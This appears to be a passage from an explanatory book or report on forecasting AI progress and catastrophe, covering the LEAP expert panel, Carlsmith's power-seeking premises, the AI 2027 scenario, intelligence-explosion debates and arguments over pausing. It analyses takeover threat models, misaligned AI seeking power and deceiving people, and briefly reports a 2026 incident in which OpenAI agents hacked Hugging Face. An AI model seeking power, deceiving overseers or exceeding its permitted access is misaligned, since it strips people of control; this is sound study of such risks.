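The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament and the 2023 study of worried and sceptical forecasters, began a more ambitious project in June 2025 and plans to continue it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces the panel, LEAP for short, in which 339 experts make forecasts every month: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

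LEAP has two advantages over a single survey. The institute can ask the same people a question again, so it can tell a change of mind from a change of respondents. It also prefers questions whose answers anyone can later check, so it can find out who forecasts well. In the first three waves, the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, although individuals within each group disagreed widely. The mix of professions on a panel may therefore matter less than expected.

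Many LEAP forecasts are conditional on one of three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day, but humans still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. A moderate scenario lies between them. All three describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it.

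The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The first report presented the average expert's answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as the chances of those scenarios happening, which the institute had not asked for.

A panelist's forecast of the panel's vote can differ a great deal from the probability she gives an outcome. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. She expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 20%, which is twice her probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects a fifth of the panel to mistake it for rapid, would also answer 20%.

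The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the votes, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts. Bouchard pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and a writer known as titotal helped persuade the institute. Within weeks it corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The correction could not repair the data, because some panelists had probably given their own probability of each scenario instead of forecasting the votes. At least one superforecaster later said he had done so.

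Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that panelists could not choose stagnation. One of the report's authors replied that "slow" would still be the best match for someone who expected less progress, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

### LEAP's forecasts from 2026

For the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity a technology of the century (level 8), agriculture a technology of the millennium (level 9) and the rise of humans a technology of the epoch (level 10). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts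 on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also compare it to electricity, but the experts thought an even greater impact (level 9 or 10) was just as likely as level 8.

The same people had answered this question in the summer of 2025. Over the next nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's average hardly moved from about 7.2. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

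Silver's scale measures how large an impact is, not whether it is good or bad. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

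The dates assume that the panel will agree at some point before 2100, which has a probability of only 80%, so the unconditional chance that it agrees by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. That chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. This time the panelists did give probabilities, but again for what a panel will say, not for AGI itself. The forecasts also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic in October, which led Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues to shorten their own timelines, and many panelists might now give earlier dates.

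The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risk. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress to the end of 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
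|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures exclude a loss of control that kills few people, which Elena thought just as likely as mass deaths. They also depend on how each expert expects governments to act, because the institute specified AI's capabilities in each scenario but left policy open. Someone who expects firm regulation and someone who expects none can both answer 10%, for very different reasons. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

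Turning the table into an unconditional forecast requires a probability for each scenario, including the moderate one. The first wave's figures are predicted votes, so they cannot serve as these probabilities.

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%. When the institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, the median was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. If the 2% risk from AI in the slow scenario is about 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%. Other causes then account for about five percentage points in both scenarios, which suggests the experts don't expect fast AI progress to make wars or pandemics much more or less likely.

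Forecasts are much higher for a less extreme outcome. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median was 70%. The public's was only 35%, though the public was less optimistic about AI overall than the experts. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the institute's next wave, which turned to AI's benefits.

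### Why the gap between slow and rapid is not the effect of speed

The Forecasting Research Institute says that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress. Worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, and some of those differences may cause catastrophes themselves. The table therefore doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

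Suppose there is an even chance that governments will race each other to build the most powerful AI. The chance of rapid rather than slow progress is 90% with a race and 10% without one. The probability of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without one, whatever the speed. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that a race is under way, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%. If progress is slow, the chance of a race is only 10%, so the risk is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. These are the experts' figures, yet in this example slowing AI down without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

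The table could also understate the effect of speeding up. If AI systems turn out to be easy to control, progress may be faster because fewer accidents would slow developers down. The rapid worlds would then be safer for a reason other than their speed.

Speed probably does matter to some extent. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But to learn how much it matters, researchers have to ask about an action. They could ask how likely catastrophe would be if a treaty limited computing power from 2027, and how likely if the same governments, in the same circumstances, signed no treaty. The answers would give the fraction of the risk that the treaty removes, which a government needs to know to decide whether the treaty is worth its drawbacks.

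### Asking language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas those of the human researchers had ranged from 0% to 70%. 88% of the models' answers had loss of control as the most likely cause.

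Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Their agreement is therefore less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had reached similar estimates separately. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including reports of the AI Impacts survey, and then use similar methods to adjust how they answer. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time.

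If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula shows that averaging n models is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, because nobody knows the true risk, but even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 241 models equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

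More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text they process) to 13.2% for models that cost $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so the rise could mean that better judgment leads to higher estimates, but it could equally be an effect of how developers train their most expensive models. A better test, which Kauk suggests, would be to train models on data that excludes published estimates and see whether they still give estimates of 10%.

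### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates of existential risk. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works here. Insurers use past cases, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. Astronomers use theory to estimate how often large asteroids hit from counts of small impacts, but there is no such theory of how societies lose control of AI. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, but people with good judgment give answers that differ by orders of magnitude.

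Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions, such as elections, doesn't show skill at predicting extinction. It is also hard to tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would do better.

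That calculation is right, but it applies to risks below 1%. If someone gave a 20% chance to events that really had a 0.1% chance, twenty forecasts about unrelated events would usually be enough to reveal the error. Most likely none of the events would happen, and the chance of that would be only about 1% if the forecasts were right. The more serious problem for the higher estimates is that there haven't been twenty similar catastrophes on which to test forecasters.

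Averaging many forecasts does not help, they argue, if the forecasters share a bias. They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. They also object that a democratic government must justify restricting what people may do, and that a number nobody can explain does not justify it. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasts of nearer events such as economic effects, which may be why Narayanan could later co-author the LEAP report.

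One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. A government that decides not to act is also relying on a guess about the future. AI Impacts defends surveying a large number of well-informed people by arguing that their guesses are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. It treats the survey's numbers as rough estimates that call for further study. The survey did at least refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it.

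Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about existential risk, offers a more sympathetic reply in *Science and speculation* (2026). She compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumours because admitting them would be worse. She suspects that if governments relaxed their scientific standards, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to make good rules for AI. But caution takes time. By her reckoning, scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus after Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. She thinks a similar delay with AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed".

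Cotra's example of the problem comes from METR's own work. An experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants did not want to do their usual tasks without AI, so they dropped out or changed what they worked on. Cotra is still hopeful, because each new generation of systems gives researchers more to test, and a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards might form much faster than it did on climate change.

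Cotra accepts that the arguments behind the existing probabilities are speculative, and she does not try to show that the probabilities are reliable. She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about how dangerous it is to wait for better evidence. That danger depends on how soon AI could become uncontrollable, which is itself one of the disputed forecasts.

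## Breaking the path to catastrophe into steps

Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may think that nobody is likely to build dangerous AI. Someone else may say 5% because they are sure that companies will build it but expect people to regain control nineteen times out of twenty. The two would want different precautions, and a single number can't tell them apart. Forecasters can bring out the difference by splitting the path into steps and multiplying, as Ana and Ben did for household poverty:

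P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to the danger of AI systems that seek power. An AI system that makes plans has a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. If its developers got the objective wrong, it may work against the people who try to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

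The table gives his six premises and his probabilities, beside the median answers of superforecasters who rated the same premises two years later.

| Premise (by 2070, assuming the premises above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people | 65% | 80% |
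| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, with a large impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
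| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his 5% includes futures in which people survive under AI systems they cannot remove. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He may not have changed his mind much about any one step, since raising each of the four middle probabilities by a fifth of its value is enough to double the result.

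Twelve people reviewed the argument and gave their own numbers, though a few merged or skipped premises. Half of them estimated 2% or less. The lowest estimate, 0.00002%, came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%. The highest, more than 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares expected society to respond so incompetently that people could well fail at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) even if it was not very hard.

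We can also use the separate numbers to calculate how much a piece of news should change each reviewer's overall estimate. David Wallace, another philosopher, gave premise 1 only 10% and reached about 2% overall. If he became certain of premise 1 and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would rise to about 17%, whereas Carlsmith's would rise from 5% to 8%. AI progress since 2021 is therefore a stronger reason for Wallace to revise his estimate than for Carlsmith.

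The superforecasters came from Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid to organise the exercise. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other's answers on a shared platform, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. They thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. If we multiply the probabilities of the first four premises, the chance that power-seeking AI does damage on the scale of a trillion dollars is similar for both, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. But the superforecasters expected humanity to keep or regain control after 95% of such disasters, while Carlsmith expected this after only 60%.

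Carlsmith moved only slightly towards them. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also regards premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, on which skilled forecasters have no special authority. Without that premise, multiplying the remaining probabilities gives 5.4% for him and 0.5% for them, so the gap shrinks from about 25-fold to about tenfold.

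### Modest differences, multiplied

Two invented forecasters, Farah and George, rate the same premises.

| Premise | Farah | George | Farah's number divided by George's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 2. Incentives | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 90% | 40% | 2.3 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
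| All six | 39% | 0.09% | 433 |

Farah thinks catastrophe is less likely than not, and George thinks it is a remote possibility, but neither holds an eccentric view about any single step. Their answers differ on average by a factor of less than three per step, which multiplies across six steps to a factor of more than four hundred. Two groups can therefore be as far apart as the worried and sceptical groups of 2023, which differed by a factor of 160, without either believing anything absurd.

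Multiplying the probabilities also makes it hard for a single argument to move someone from one camp to the other. If Farah persuades George that disempowerment is four times as likely as he thought, his overall estimate rises from 0.09% to 0.36%. That is still a sceptic's estimate, so she would have to win several such arguments to bring him into the other camp.

### Where the multiplication misleads

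The most common mistake is to treat the steps as independent, when the probability of each step should assume that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, so each has a 50% chance overall. Treating them as independent gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, but the right answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. It is higher because once one thing has gone wrong, control is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second to 82% and, if that also goes wrong, the chance of the third to 89%.

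Multiplying a panel's medians can cause a similar error, because some people are pessimistic about every step. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked them about all six together, their median was 1%.

Long chains of steps also tend to give low probabilities. If people never give a step more than 90%, their answer for ten steps cannot be higher than 35%, even if the true probability of each step is 99% and of all ten is 90%. Soares and Kokotajlo both raised this worry, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, in their reviews. Soares and another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, suggested asking instead what must go right for humanity to survive. Perhaps developers must find a method of control that works, every leading developer must use it, and nobody must misuse the obedient systems that result. If each has an 80% chance given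 the others before it, the chance of a good outcome is 51%. Carlsmith replied that refusing to split up a claim can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added an appendix that uses fewer premises and states them both as what must go wrong and as what must go right. If someone gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from one version and 49% from the other, at least one of their lists is wrong.

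A chain of steps covers only one route to catastrophe, so the total risk is at least the product of the chain's probabilities. Lifland's numbers gave 30% for Carlsmith's route, and he put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%. Carlsmith's premises leave out people who use obedient AI to seize power. On a narrow reading of "deployed", they also leave out the system that worries Christiano, which never leaves the data centre where it was trained.

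Finally, people can pick numbers to suit a conclusion they already hold, perhaps without noticing. Cutting each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a quarter lowers the result from 5% to 0.9%, and no single change would look suspicious. A partial safeguard is to write down an overall estimate first, then work through the steps, and publish both.

### What a written scenario adds

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, covers the same subject through a month-by-month story. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research. In late 2027, with a Chinese rival only months behind, the company finds evidence that its best system is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. A small committee must decide whether to keep using the system. In the race ending, the committee chooses to keep using it, and AI systems eventually kill nearly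 everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company returns to a safer design whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, though a handful of them hold a great deal of power.

The story shows things that six premises cannot, such as who makes the decision, what they know at the time and how many months they have. It also connects the steps, because the rival's progress is the reason for taking the risk with alignment. A forecaster who rates each premise separately could easily miss that connection. A dated story also includes details that readers can check within a year or two, whereas Carlsmith's "by 2070" gives them very little to check before then.

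Readers rarely notice how much each added step lowers a story's probability. If the scenario depends on twenty developments, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is about 1%. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations with the United States gave it a higher probability than others gave to the break alone. The scenario has two endings, but they need not be equally likely or the only ones possible. Someone can therefore agree with Kokotajlo that losing control is more likely than not and still expect almost nothing in his scenario to happen as written.

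### The loop in AI research

In *AI 2027*, everything after the first few months depends on AI doing AI research. Carlsmith's chain includes that step in premise 1 instead of listing it separately, because he chose to put less weight on self-improvement than some other writers did. Automated AI research has since become the most disputed early step.

The argument begins with a feedback loop in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, and these find still better algorithms. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research group Forethought, describes the extreme case, in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter with no new chips or data centres. Such an intelligence explosion would be faster and harder to govern than one that required new factories.

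Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. If every doubling of software efficiency doubles the speed of research, progress accelerates only when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so something outside the calculation, such as hardware limits, would have to stop them. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

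Nobody knows which side of the line AI research is on. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. But it also finds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. As Forethought notes, AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions.

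Experiments are the most obvious brake. If half of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8 times.

Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. People who expect an explosion can answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. But experiments that use little compute may be misleading. Forethought gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which works well only at large scale, so an automated researcher with little compute might test such an idea and reject it.

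Experts also dispute whether AI research resembles the tasks at which AI already excels. Patel argues that it does. An AI system recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours, and Patel says it did so without being able to ask deep questions of its own. He expects tireless searching to be even more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians, because the companies mostly want to know which training recipe works and care little why. Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that a system cannot game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that developers can already measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and that they could add other measures, such as how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

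Patel also paid for a study of why pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. He takes this as support for his view, because the data improved mainly through filtering and artificial generation, which machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other fields. However, METR's failure to get useful evaluations from AI models suggests that Wu's objection is stronger outside pretraining.

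### What LEAP's experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed the fourth wave of its LEAP panel around this loop and ran it from 20 November to 20 December 2025. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030, of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years ahead of the forecast. A reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it sounds, because there were only 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three of them. GPT-5.2 brought the total to five.

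The panel's economic forecasts show little sign of an explosion. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, an increase of about 40%, and to $32 million by 2040. The median expert gave a 5% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The experts expected the share of new hires with a year's experience or less at 15 large technology companies to stay near 7% until 2040, well below the 15% of 2019 and 2023. They also expected the capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, in line with official projections.

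Medians don't show the views of people who expect an explosion. A quarter of the superforecasters thought AI would solve at least 60% of the hard programming problems by 2030. Forecasters also reached similar numbers for opposite reasons. Some attributed high company values to a bubble, and others to AI agents that would let companies earn much more without hiring. Agreement on such a number is therefore weak evidence that people agree about the loop.

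### OpenAI's loss record

New evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss on 22 November 2026. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability q to the piece that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log q, so a lower loss means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measured the loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

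According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

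A loop in which AI improves AI would produce a bend like this, but so would other causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power for larger runs. If so, the fast decline should end once that backlog of research is used up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data.

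Loss also doesn't reflect the capability a model gains after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, over nearly three years of rapid progress. The reverse has now happened too, with a bend in the loss that doesn't appear in two broad indices of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

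METR's conclusion that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is open to similar doubts. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited the first doubling to AI systems doing research, so the second may be the same technique arriving late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this account, since it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. METR did have access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, which makes its conclusion harder to dismiss than one based only on a trend in capabilities. OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining improved a great deal in 2026, but only weak evidence that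 AI caused the improvement.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on the loop

In their debate of 27 November 2026, Erdil told Patel that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in this loop. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that AI, with a fixed stock of chips, could improve its own software many times over and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He therefore gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that it will then probably accelerate a lot. He thinks AI's present weaknesses, such as the amount of data it needs to learn something, would soon disappear.

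Each figure is the product of two probabilities, that AI fully automates its own research in time and that an explosion follows if it does. Kokotajlo could reach his figure with 75% × 70%, or 53%. Erdil's 20% might be 80% × 25% or 40% × 50%. His stated reason suggests that he mainly doubts the second step. If so, automated research in 2027 would not change his mind, because he would still want to see whether an explosion followed. He expects AI that year to be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

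### Alignment, takeover and the response

Whether an explosion becomes a catastrophe depends first on alignment. Carlsmith's reviewers estimated the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and their estimates ranged from 0.1% (Thorstad) to 95% (Soares). Ben Garfinkel, who estimated 15%, thought developers might find it easy to select systems that do not seek power. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such capable systems without first understanding their goals. Kokotajlo and Erdil argued over a newer piece of evidence, that today's systems mostly seem to be nice, and over how far this will hold for systems much more powerful than people.

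Christiano expects current methods to work for the next few generations of models. But in Patel's interview he gives no single approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. If three approaches each had a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works would be 78% if they were independent, but 40% if they would all fail for the same reason. Christiano hopes AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, which would require people to trust those systems with the problem before it is solved.

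The dispute over premise 5, takeover, is largely about whether people will get a warning they can use. Leopold Aschenbrenner's review gave takeover a 20% chance, because many developers would be competing, governments could control computing power, and other AI systems would help with defence. He made exceptions for a very sudden jump in capability and for many systems deceiving people together over a long time. Kokotajlo gave it 95% and saw many ways that people might never get a usable warning. Soares argued that only a narrow range of systems would be strong enough to cause a disaster but weak enough for people to stop.

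Something like a warning came in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel (2026) discusses the incident with Cotra, who helped investigate it, under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Some response has followed over the year. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that AI companies had agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards. People who expect society to adapt can cite that agreement, while pessimists can point out that nobody has slowed down.

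### Whether slowing down would lower the risk

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if AI development moves as fast as possible. Christiano wants companies to pause research on algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong.

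Christiano's argument for a pause and the familiar worry that it would give less careful developers the lead both fit one inequality. Let r be the risk at full speed, a the risk if the leader slows down and stays ahead, b the risk if it slows down and a rival overtakes it, and q the chance of being overtaken. Slowing down lowers the risk if

(1 − q) × a + q × b < r.

With r at 30%, a at 10% and b at 40%, a slowdown helps as long as q is below two thirds. If the rival is more reckless and b is 60%, q has to be below 40%. Two people can therefore agree that full speed is very dangerous and still disagree about a pause. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress do not supply these numbers. Better security and a treaty that binds the rivals would each lower q.

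It also matters what slows down. Pachocki proposed a shared safety standard under which each company would stop at an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but warns that limiting loss has drawbacks. Lorica explains that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and could spend the waiting time inventing better ways to train. If gw is right about OpenAI, its record shows the danger, because pretraining stalled for two years and the delayed gains then came within months. The pause on algorithmic research that Christiano proposes would avoid this better than a limit on loss,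 but it would be harder to verify because companies can develop new ideas without constructing new buildings.

Kokotajlo urges a pause, but Erdil thinks it is too early for one. They agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. This advice holds whether the chance of an explosion before 2029 is 20% or 50%.

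## Tracing the path from capable AI to the economy and daily life

An intelligence explosion that stayed under control would at first change little outside a few data centres. Before AI can affect what most people earn, what they pay for things or what they die of, someone has to turn a capable system into a product, people have to start using it, and firms and public services have to reorganise their work around it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the first stages invention, innovation and adoption, and argue that each has its own timescale. Narayanan illustrates the stages with software in his slides on the same argument. A large language model is an invention, a code editor built around it is a product, and early adopters use AI to make simple apps. Adaptation comes last, perhaps with software tailored to each user.

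### How quickly people put AI to use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because safety limited how much testing could expand at each step. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

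Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's harms, like its benefits, come from deployment, so slow deployment delays both. They want governments to prepare for shocks that nobody can predict. They note that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had feared did not happen.

The AI Futures Project, which quotes much of this evidence, replies that the evidence describes the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, install it and train its staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The project also thinks its scenario requires only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt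 AI quickly. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long delay in self-driving cars may show only that AI needed too much data, which could change.

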